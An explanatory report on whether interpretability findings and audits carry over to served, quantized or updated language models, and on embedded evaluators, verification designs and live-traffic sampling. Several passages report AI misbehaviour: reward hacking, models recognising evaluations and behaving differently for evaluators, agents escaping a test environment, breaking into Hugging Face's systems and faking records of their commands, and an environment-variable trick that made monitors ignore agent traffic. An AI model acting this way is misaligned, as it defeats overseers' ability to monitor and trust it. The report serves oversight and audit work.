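The library can also centre the output matrix, which subtracts the same amount from every logit. According to TransformerLens' *transformer lens.HookedTransformer*, this changes the logits but not the log probabilities. Another option subtracts the average from whatever each layer adds to the running activations. This is harmless if the network uses LayerNorm, which subtracts the average anyway, but it would change what an RMSNorm network computes, because RMSNorm doesn't subtract the average.

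TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* tells users not to expect matching logits after folding. The recommended loader in TransformerLens 3.0 keeps the original weights by default, so two studies of the same model may use different coordinates depending on the library version and settings.

A bigger change comes from replacing part of the network with a simplified stand-in. The usual tool is a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites the activations $x$ as a much longer list of features $h$, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $x$. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, write the two steps as

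$$h=\sigma(W_E\,x+b_E),\qquad \hat x=W_D\,h+b_D$$

where $\sigma$ sets most features to zero. The rebuilt $\hat x$ is never perfect, so an error $e=x-\hat x$ remains. A researcher who runs the network on $\hat x$ is studying a different network. Adding $e$ back restores the original output for that text, but then part of the computation goes through a term that nobody has explained.

| Change | Same function, in exact arithmetic? | Same activations? |
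|---|---|---|
| Correct re-implementation | Yes | Yes, where both programs compute them |
| Folded normalization weights | Yes | No, just after normalization |
| Centred output matrix | Same probabilities, shifted logits | Yes, up to the logits |
| Quantized weights | No | No |
| Autoencoder in place of activations | No | Approximately |
| Autoencoder plus recorded error | Yes, on the recorded text | Yes, on the recorded text |

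Most of the disagreement is about quantized models, because knowing which settings a study used is enough to undo folding or centring exactly, but not to undo quantization.

### How far a probe's score can move

Robustness is easiest to argue for with a *linear probe*, which detects a concept by taking a weighted sum of the activations. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a linear signal for reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Goodfire found the signal by comparing average activations across simple synthetic coding examples.

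If the probe has weights $w$ and offset $b$, its score is $s=w\cdot a+b$, and it raises a flag when $s$ passes a threshold. Suppose the served model's activations are $a'$ where the analysed model's were $a$. The offset cancels, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the rest:

$$|s'-s|=|w\cdot(a'-a)|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert a'-a\rVert$$

If $w$ has norm 1 and the activations change by 0.3, the score changes by at most 0.3, so no decision with a margin above 0.3 can flip.

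For example, let $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $a=(2,1)$, with no offset and a threshold of 1.5. The score is 2.0, so the margin is 0.5. The worst change of length 0.3 is $(-0.18,\,-0.24)$, which points directly opposite $w$ and lowers the score to 1.7. The change $(0.24,\,-0.18)$ is just as long but leaves the score at 2.0, because it is at right angles to $w$. In a network with 4,096 activations per token, most directions are nearly at right angles to any given probe, so a random change of length 0.3 would typically move the score by about $0.3/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.005.

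The bound is more useful when a provider will disclose only how far the activations moved, since an auditor who can read the served activations could run the probe on them directly. A single measured limit covers every linear probe of norm 1 at that layer, including probes nobody has built yet. The compressed activation fingerprints that Karvonen and colleagues proposed for replay could be used to estimate that movement. With eight numbers per token, the estimate would typically be off by about a quarter, so an auditor would want to average over many tokens.

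The same reasoning applies to a model's final choice. If no logit moves by more than $\epsilon$, the leading candidate can lose at most $\epsilon$ and its rival can gain at most $\epsilon$, so the choice can change only if the lead was at most $2\epsilon$. Angelakis (2026), in *qZACH-ViT*, compared logits before and after converting 210 small medical-image classifiers to run with 8-bit integers. Across 964,920 pairs of predictions, 240 labels changed, and in every case the lead was at most twice the largest logit error for that image. That result follows from the arithmetic above, so it shows only that the measurements are consistent. The error sizes are more informative. The largest logit error was at most about 0.0002 for half of the images and at most 0.0145 for 99% of them.

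The original classifiers had already been trained with simulated 8-bit rounding. The comparison therefore shows that a careful conversion can preserve a model trained for it, but gives little evidence about compressing a model trained without that rounding.

### Thresholds, layers and long texts

The bound does not guarantee that decisions near the threshold stay the same, and those may be the decisions that matter for safety monitors. In Angelakis's test, about one label in 4,000 changed. A monitor that flags one request in 10,000 could lose all its flags and still have a smaller share of its labels change, so an auditor should count changes among the flagged cases separately.

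Changes can also accumulate from layer to layer. Suppose every layer adds a rounding difference of $r$ and stretches the differences it receives by a factor $g$. After $L$ layers, the total is at most

$$d_L=r\,\frac{g^L-1}{g-1}$$

With $r=0.01$ and $g=1.05$, the limit is 0.24 after 16 layers and 0.75 after 32. A margin of 0.3 would therefore protect a probe at layer 16 but not one at layer 32. Real layers can shrink differences as well as stretch them, so the auditor has to measure the change at the layer the study used. In a mixture-of-experts model, rounding can cause a large, sudden change if it sends a token to a different expert.

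Long texts cause a different problem, because the activations no longer correspond once the two systems have chosen different tokens. Feeding both systems the same recorded text avoids this, but it doesn't remove errors in the KV cache. The systems use the cache to compute every later token, so a check on short prompts may not hold for a long document.

Some sparse autoencoders use a rule called JumpReLU, which sets a feature to zero unless its value exceeds a cut-off. If the cut-off is 1.00, a drop in the value from 1.02 to 0.98 sets the feature to zero.

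### Quantized image classifiers

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, tested whether quantization changes the explanations of image classifiers' predictions. They fine-tuned five convolutional networks to tell pizza from steak or bikes from bicycles, then quantized the weights to 8 and 4 bits. They describe the loss of accuracy as marginal but don't tabulate it. To map the image regions behind each prediction, they used Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from the network's last convolutional layer, and LIME, which alters the image many times and records how the prediction changes. The table gives the average correlation between LIME heatmaps from the original and quantized networks, where 1 is perfect agreement.

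| Network | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| VGG19 | 0.963 | 0.831 |
| ResNet18 | 0.825 | 0.556 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.384 | 0.284 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.228 | 0.109 |

The type of network mattered more than the number of bits. Grad-CAM maps were more stable than LIME explanations, with a correlation of 0.670 even for EfficientNet-B0 at 8 bits. Some of the LIME disagreement may come from LIME itself, because it alters its inputs at random and two runs on the same network can differ. Running LIME twice on each network would show how much.

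Rabbi and colleagues also removed the regions ranked most important in each heatmap and measured how fast the network's confidence fell. The results were similar at every precision. They conclude that explanations of the quantized networks remain faithful to those networks, although they may no longer match explanations of the original. This helps a researcher who can repeat the analysis on the served copy. However, EfficientNet-B0's heatmaps got similar scores despite being very different, so the removal test may not be sensitive enough to distinguish a good explanation from a mediocre one.

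When quantization turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, the Grad-CAM map usually changed too. At 8 bits, average correlations for the food images whose predictions changed this way ranged from −0.63 to −0.05, depending on the network.

Angelakis found much greater stability. The classifiers in that study build each class score from the evidence in separate patches of the image, so the explanation is part of the calculation. After conversion, the evidence maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.99996 with the originals. However, cosine similarity is a weak test here, because it was still 0.963 after Angelakis replaced the learned weights with random ones. The overlap between the most important tenth of the patches is a better measure, at 97% after conversion and 11% after randomization, compared with 10% expected by chance.

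Both studies cover only image models. The networks that Rabbi and colleagues tested are not transformers, and Angelakis's networks have about 250,000 weights each, so neither study provides much evidence about large language models.

### Quantized language models

The closest test on language models is by Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*. Duan took a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model and kept it fixed. The same text then went through the original model and through copies with weights rounded to between 8 and 4 bits. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activity in the two models, token by token. A feature "survived" if the correlation was above 0.9, was "degraded" between 0.5 and 0.9, and was "damaged" below that. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights:

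| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

Quantizing the model to 7 bits lowered its perplexity, so it seemed to improve, but nearly a fifth of its features degraded. When perplexity was measured differently, the 6-bit copy also seemed to improve, although only about half of its features had survived. An auditor who relied on perplexity would have missed this damage. The much smaller Pythia-70M lost features in a similar way. Comparing unquantized Pythia with itself gave a correlation of exactly 1, so the method itself does not introduce differences.

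These results do not show that half of a typical served model's features are unreliable. Commercial services mostly use 8 or 4 bits, and nearly all features survived at 8 bits. Feature survival was poor at 4 bits, but so was the copy's perplexity, and few companies would serve such a model. Duan used the simplest method, which rounds each weight to the nearest available value, while methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the values more carefully. Even the original Gemma model predicted the test text poorly, with a perplexity of 459 under one protocol and 46 under the other, so the apparent improvements may not reflect normal use. The survival rate also depends on the threshold used. For 6-bit Pythia, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.95 cuts the rate from 80% to 44%.

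Duan's data help predict which findings are at risk. On 6-bit Gemma, only 5% of the features in the quarter with the weakest peaks survived, against 92% in the quarter with the strongest. Rare features were no more fragile than common ones once Duan accounted for their strength. But the study left out features active on 0.1% of tokens or fewer, and a feature that signals a rare danger could easily fall into that group.

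Gupte and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about pruning, which compresses a model by setting some weights to zero. They removed half of the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, and autoencoders trained on the original models worked almost as well on the pruned ones. But when Duan pruned Gemma by a different method, only 39% of features survived, even though the method removed just 16% of the weights.

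The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Gupte and colleagues mainly measured how well the autoencoder could rebuild the activations and separate concepts, whereas Duan checked whether each feature was still active on the same tokens. An autoencoder can rebuild activations well from a somewhat different mix of features. Duan's measure is therefore the relevant one for audit claims about a particular feature.

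Singh and Sajjad (2025) also report reassuring results in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*. They applied common 8-bit and 4-bit methods to models with up to about seven billion weights and saw no drastic change that should discourage quantization. The share of "dead" neurons, which stay near zero on all the test data, hardly changed. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, it was 23.4% at both 16 and 4 bits. The number of neurons with a large influence on the answer was less stable. In Mistral-7B's first layer, it fell from 513 at 16 bits to 444 at 8 bits and 142 at 4 bits. Even when such a count stays the same, it may include different neurons, so counts are weak evidence that a finding about particular neurons still holds.

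None of these three studies tested whether a safety probe keeps its accuracy on a quantized language model, or whether a *circuit* (a set of components that together produce some behaviour) still works the same way. Duan names such tests as the next step. The evidence so far gives some reason to expect findings to carry over to 8-bit copies, but it supports repeating the analysis on copies that use fewer than 8 bits.

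### Reading the served model's activations

Some companies avoid the problem by running interpretability tools on the served model. Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work with nearer-term safety benefits. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss problems. Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools that translate activations into text, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

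Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such translator in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model had recognised an evaluation without saying so. As with a sparse autoencoder, the reconstruction is imperfect, and a plausible description can be wrong.

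Activation probes take relatively little compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews activity and an agent that investigates it. According to the LessWrong post *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*, these probes check every token the model produces. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use probes to screen for misuse, and a language model examines the suspicious cases. The newsletter *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* reports that Anthropic's probes read all layers, while Google DeepMind's read a single middle layer.

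A probe that runs inside the served model reads the activations that produced the answer, so its readings don't have to carry over from another copy. If its builders fitted it on a full-precision research copy, they still have to confirm that it works on the served model's activations. They can run labelled examples through the production system and count the probe's mistakes, or refit the probe there.

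Showing that a probe still works on the served model doesn't confirm an earlier study's account of how the model reaches its answers, because a probe can keep working after the computation around it has changed. It also helps outsiders very little when the model is closed, since they can't see its activations and have to rely on the company's report. Anyone can fit a probe to an open model, but each host may serve a different quantized copy. Goodfire measured reward hacking in Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, and a company that used a probe for reward hacking on one of these models would need to test it on its own copy.

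### What a study should record

Many disputes about carry-over would be easier to settle if researchers saved enough for someone else to repeat the measurement.

| What to save | What it lets others check |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights files, tokenizer and chat template | That they have the same model and inputs |
| Library versions, folding and centring settings, and attention implementation | That their activations use the same coordinates |
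| Number formats of the weights, activations and cache, and the type of chip | How much rounding to expect |
| The layer, the token positions, and whether the reading comes before or after normalization | That they are reading the same values |
| The probe's weights, offset and threshold, or the autoencoder and its typical error | That they get the same scores |
| Token sequences with their activations and logits | How far the served model differs |
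| How far each score was from the threshold | How many decisions could flip |

With such a record, a provider could run the saved token sequences through its production software and report the size of the changes. If 2% of the study's scores lay within 0.3 of the threshold, and no activation vector moved by more than 0.3, a probe of norm 1 could classify at most 2% of the study's cases differently. The researchers should also run the analysed model twice and report how much the two runs differ, so that others can distinguish ordinary noise from a real change.

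Saved activations are not enough to confirm a claim about cause and effect. If a study found that suppressing a feature makes a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, someone has to suppress that feature in the served model and see whether the refusals disappear. The provider would have to build a way to do this into its serving software, or let researchers run the experiment on an exact copy of the production system.

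## Whether access and trust can tie an audit to later traffic

After an audit ends, the provider may go on serving the model for months. In that time it can release new weights under the old name, move traffic to other chips, or change the rules that route requests between variants. A perfect match on the day of the audit therefore doesn't show which model is in service a week later. One proposed remedy is to put auditors inside the company, where they can look up which checkpoint is in service. The other is to collect evidence that outsiders can check without trusting the company.

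### Evaluators inside the company

In an *embedded assessment*, outside evaluators get much the same access as employees to a company's systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) compares this arrangement with resident inspectors in other industries. An American slaughterhouse can't operate without a federal inspector present, and every US nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors.

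In the simplest case, an embedded evaluator could quickly check whether the model they tested is the one in service. They would note the hash of the tested weights, look up which files the production servers had loaded and when, and read the routing rules. If the records mentioned a compressed copy, the evaluator could ask the engineer who made it. An evaluator who stayed could repeat the check after every update. Charnock and colleagues recommend a continuous presence because a company's systems change too fast for occasional visits.

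In one of two early trials, in March 2026, a staff member from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its internal AI agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made Claude Code's traffic look as if it came from somewhere else, so the monitors ignored it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. A deployment log could have a similar fault and label a response with the wrong model. An evaluator might discover this by sending requests through the system, but wouldn't by only reading the log.

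The second trial showed that internal records can be incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. They estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, agents had used techniques to fake the record of their own commands. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits.

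### The promises of September 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and proposed embedded evaluators to verify the slowdown. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that Amodei promised the evaluators access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

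According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the companies' commitments extend to training, evaluation and deployment. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, wants evaluators to try to verify or falsify each of a developer's safety claims. It warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims to test, including that a model never tried to subvert its developers during internal deployment.

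The same method would suit a claim such as "every answer sold under this name since June came from the weights you tested", which is easy to falsify because one counterexample is enough. But so far the plans focus on what happens inside the company. Charnock and colleagues' minimum programme covers monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, and model alignment. The alignment part could include reading samples of public traffic for signs of misbehaviour, but confirming which model produced that traffic is a separate task.

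On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Apollo Research, one of the four, describes its part in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Six people will spend four months at OpenAI studying training, evaluations and internal deployment, under rules that limit their access. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what it was not allowed to examine. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

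Other critics doubt that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and go to the Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends. The lawyer Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both distrust Anthropic's right to redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary material, although Amodei said the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. To counter capture, Charnock and colleagues propose that other staff at the evaluators' own organisation periodically review the findings. An open letter with more than 100 signatories, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asks for full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings, and several evaluation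 organisations at each company, free to disagree in public.

These safeguards matter less for checking a model's identity than for judging its risk. An evaluator who is friendly to the company could be generous in deciding whether a model is "safe enough", but checking whether two hashes match doesn't require that kind of judgement. The company could still show a friendly evaluator an incomplete list of servers, and outsiders would have no way to tell.

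### Which version the evaluators tested

Most outside evaluators have worked through an interface to a checkpoint the company chose. Charnock and colleagues list three kinds: pre-release checkpoints, variants with the usual refusals removed, and models the company uses only internally. A variant without refusals helps show what a model can do, but it deliberately differs from the product, so its results can't show how often the released model refuses.

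Until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo objects that this is too late to catch dangers that arise during development. But the final checkpoint is the best one for matching an audit to a product, and an evaluator who moves to earlier checkpoints makes that match less certain. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, with pre-release checkpoints. Testing both the final model and earlier checkpoints, as Apollo did there, shows how behaviour changed before release.

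For such tests to be useful later, a system card (the report a company publishes with a model) would need to give the hash of the checkpoint each evaluator tested, the hash of the released checkpoint, and a list of the changes between them. If the card only describes the tested model with a phrase such as "a near-final version", readers have to guess whether the last round of training affected the result.

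Evaluators and users may see different behaviour even when the weights are identical. In August 2026 the non-profit lab Transluce reported that models answered the same tasks differently when researchers changed only the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An embedded evaluator who tests the model from a company laptop might therefore get more cautious answers than other users get from the same model.

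### Audrey Tang's three steps

Audrey Tang, who helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023, thinks the public should not have to rely on anyone's access. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that even when an inspector's tools are open source, no outsider can confirm that the inspector tested the system now in use, or that the published transcript is complete. The model served under a name like "Model 4.5" might also change from one day to the next.

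Tang proposes that each deployed snapshot carry a hash as part of its model name, and that the provider serve it with deterministic software so that others can reproduce its answers. The provider would run the tests for the system card inside a trusted execution environment, which would record and sign the complete transcripts. The provider would also place a copy of the deployed system in escrow, to be released on a schedule fixed in advance, perhaps once public models have overtaken it on every tracked risk. After the release, anyone could check the hash and rerun the tests. Before then, zero-knowledge proofs could show that the model identified by the hash had produced particular outputs.

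The escrow, the most original part, gives a provider a reason not to lie about its weights now, even if nobody can check yet, because it expects people to examine the real ones in two years. But the penalty comes late, perhaps long after the harm, and the company might no longer exist by then. The hash in the model's name is only the provider's claim until someone replays an answer, which for a closed model requires either access to the weights or one of those proofs. The escrowed copy would also need to include the router and the system prompts, since changes to these have degraded answers while the weights stayed the same.

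### A design for parties that trust each other very little

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, has published a verification design for the hardest case, in which rival governments police an agreement about AI. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* assumes that the company and its government may cheat together, and that the inspectors may try to steal the company's secrets. Such an agreement might allow only approved models to be deployed, in which case inspectors, like auditors, would need to confirm that the model in service is the one they approved.

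The design collects evidence with network taps, the same kind of traffic-hashing devices that Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues proposed for replay. The company keeps the original data and a list of which hashes belong to which requests. When the inspectors challenge some of the hashes, the matching data goes into an isolated evaluation room on the company's site. There, each side's own computer checks the data against the hashes, reruns the request on the model the company says it used, and checks that the model is on the approved list. The computers compare verdicts, and if they agree, the inspectors learn only the result.

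Neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya thinks it is close to impossible for rivals to prove to each other that a modern processor has no hidden flaws, so both sides only have to trust parts that are simple enough to inspect, such as one-way optical links and glass splitters that copy the light in a fibre. With a splitter, the company can see everything the inspectors' taps send out and confirm that it consists only of correct hashes.

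The system relies heavily on physical security instead. Somebody has to watch who enters the data centre and what they touch, check for radio or acoustic signals, and make sure that no cable bypasses the taps. The company must also be able to account for nearly all the data leaving its servers by rerunning the work that produced it. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than a hundredth. The proposal is a working draft and leaves some basic questions open, including where the inspectors' end of the system would be.

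The design can deter cheating without catching every violation. Cankaya borrows the idea of a *covert adversary*, which cheats only if it can stay hidden. It gives up when the chance of detection multiplied by the cost of being caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose cheating would gain a company \$10 million, being caught would cost it \$25 million, and the chance of detection is 50%. The expected loss is \$12.5 million, so cheating doesn't pay. But if the company can explain away half of the detected mismatches as malfunctions, the expected loss falls to \$6.25 million and cheating pays again.

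A failed match can result from a substituted model, a false record of the settings, or a flipped bit in memory, and inspectors can't tell which from the mismatch alone. The agreement will soon collapse if they treat every mismatch as fraud, but it will deter nobody if they accept every excuse. Cankaya therefore asks both sides to test the system for typical false alarms beforehand and agree on how an investigation will proceed. In this design, only a missing record or one that doesn't match its hash counts as an outright failure.

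An ordinary regulator would hardly need one-way optical links, but it would be just as useful in a commercial audit for the company to commit to its records before anyone chooses which ones to check.

### Random checks of live traffic

If a provider answers a share $f$ of requests with another model, and the auditor picks $n$ requests independently and at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one substituted answer is $1-(1-f)^n$. If $f$ is 1%, a sample of 299 requests has a 95% chance of including one. The same calculation applies to Anthropic's misrouted requests.

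Including a substituted answer is not the same as detecting it. Suppose the auditor's check recognises only one substitute in five. The chance of catching at least one is then

$$1-(1-0.01\times 0.2)^{299}\approx 45\%$$

and the auditor needs 1,497 requests to get back to 95%. False alarms are just as troublesome. If the check wrongly flags 1% of genuine answers, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one flag from a provider that has substituted nothing. In a sample of 299, an honest provider would collect about three flags. A provider that substituted 1% of answers would collect about six, even if the check caught every one, and chance alone could easily blur that difference. With 3,000 requests the expected numbers are 30 and about 60, which are much easier to tell apart. Bit-for-bit replay, which gives no false alarms, needs far fewer requests.

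The formula also requires each request to be chosen independently. In Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, a user who reached the wrong servers once was likely to reach them again. An auditor who took 299 requests from ten users might have learned little more than from ten requests, so auditors should sample from all users, regions and times of day.

A sample of all traffic is also a poor way to check a rare kind of request. If the provider diverts only certain biology questions, and these make up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 299 requests has about a 26% chance of including at least one. The auditor should draw a separate sample from each category that matters to the audit. Another model may legitimately answer some of these requests, as when Anthropic sends flagged biology requests for Fable 5 to Opus 5, so the records have to show which model answered and why.

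The provider must not know in advance which requests the auditor will check. Otherwise it could serve the audited model for those 299 requests and another model for the rest, and every check would pass however large $f$ was. The provider should publish a hash of each day's records before the auditor draws the sample, and the draw should use random numbers that neither side controls. As with replay, customers' own copies or network taps would have to show that the records are complete.

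Sampling has to continue for as long as the model is in service. If a provider began replacing 1% of answers, an auditor who checks ten requests a day would take ten days, on average, to reach the first substituted answer. Checking 100 a day would cut the wait to one day.

Sampling real traffic also gets around models' tendency to behave differently for evaluators. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that reading random conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. His objection is a good reason to keep doing full audits. It is weaker against sampling that only confirms that an earlier audit still applies, because auditors then need to match each answer to a model, not find new dangers.

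### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the companies that sign it to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their models. The code calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Under the code, a company should also update its report on a model when the model's capabilities change materially, for instance through further training or new tools.

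In the United States, state laws impose the most specific duties. Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and to publish a new report when they deploy a substantially modified model. An annual compliance audit falls far short of checking live traffic. A provider could pass one in January and serve a different copy in February, and the provider would initially decide whether that copy counted as "substantially modified".

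A White House accord of September 29, 2026 calls on developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain from stricter qualifications, though her point about the accord's wording doesn't depend on that. She also warns that customers may read a favourable but narrow report as a broader endorsement. This could happen if they took a report on one checkpoint to cover the whole service.

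### Which changes should reopen an audit

The UK's AI Security Institute has published its own triggers for testing. It lists significant changes after deployment, such as model updates, new tools like web search, fine-tuning for a particular field, and longer context windows. It also lists outside developments, such as a new way to defeat safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add greater computing power when the model answers, changes to monitoring or agents' permissions, and serious incidents.

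Repeating a whole audit after each of these would be impractical for a service that changes every week, and often unnecessary. The response can depend on what the change is able to affect:

| Change | What it can affect | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New or further-trained weights | Any behaviour | Repeat the audit |
| Quantized copy, new chips or new kernels | Usually small numerical differences, occasionally serious faults | Compare with the audited version, then repeat any part whose conclusion might change |
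| System prompt, reasoning effort or sampling settings | Behaviour in one product | Rerun the audit's prompts through that product |
| New tools, longer context or more computing per answer | What people can do with the model | Repeat the tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Routing rules or safety filters | Which model or safeguard a request meets | Read the new rules and sample the affected traffic |
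| Serious incident or failed safeguard | Confidence in the audit itself | Investigate that failure first |
| New jailbreak or agent software from outsiders | What people can do with an unchanged model | Test again with the new method |

In the last case every hash still matches, yet the audit is out of date.

The auditor should compare each new version with the one in the audit, not with the one it replaced. Suppose an audit can tolerate changed verdicts in up to 0.8% of cases, and each update changes the verdict in 0.2%. Each update is within the limit when compared with the version before it, but after five updates the total could reach 1%.

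Someone also has to tell the auditor that a change has happened. Charnock and colleagues admit that many triggers are visible only inside the company, so the auditor depends on prompt and honest reports. An embedded evaluator could receive the deployment system's notices directly. Regular tests, such as Chauvin and colleagues' hourly checks of log probabilities, can give outsiders a partial warning by revealing that something has changed, even if the provider hasn't announced it.
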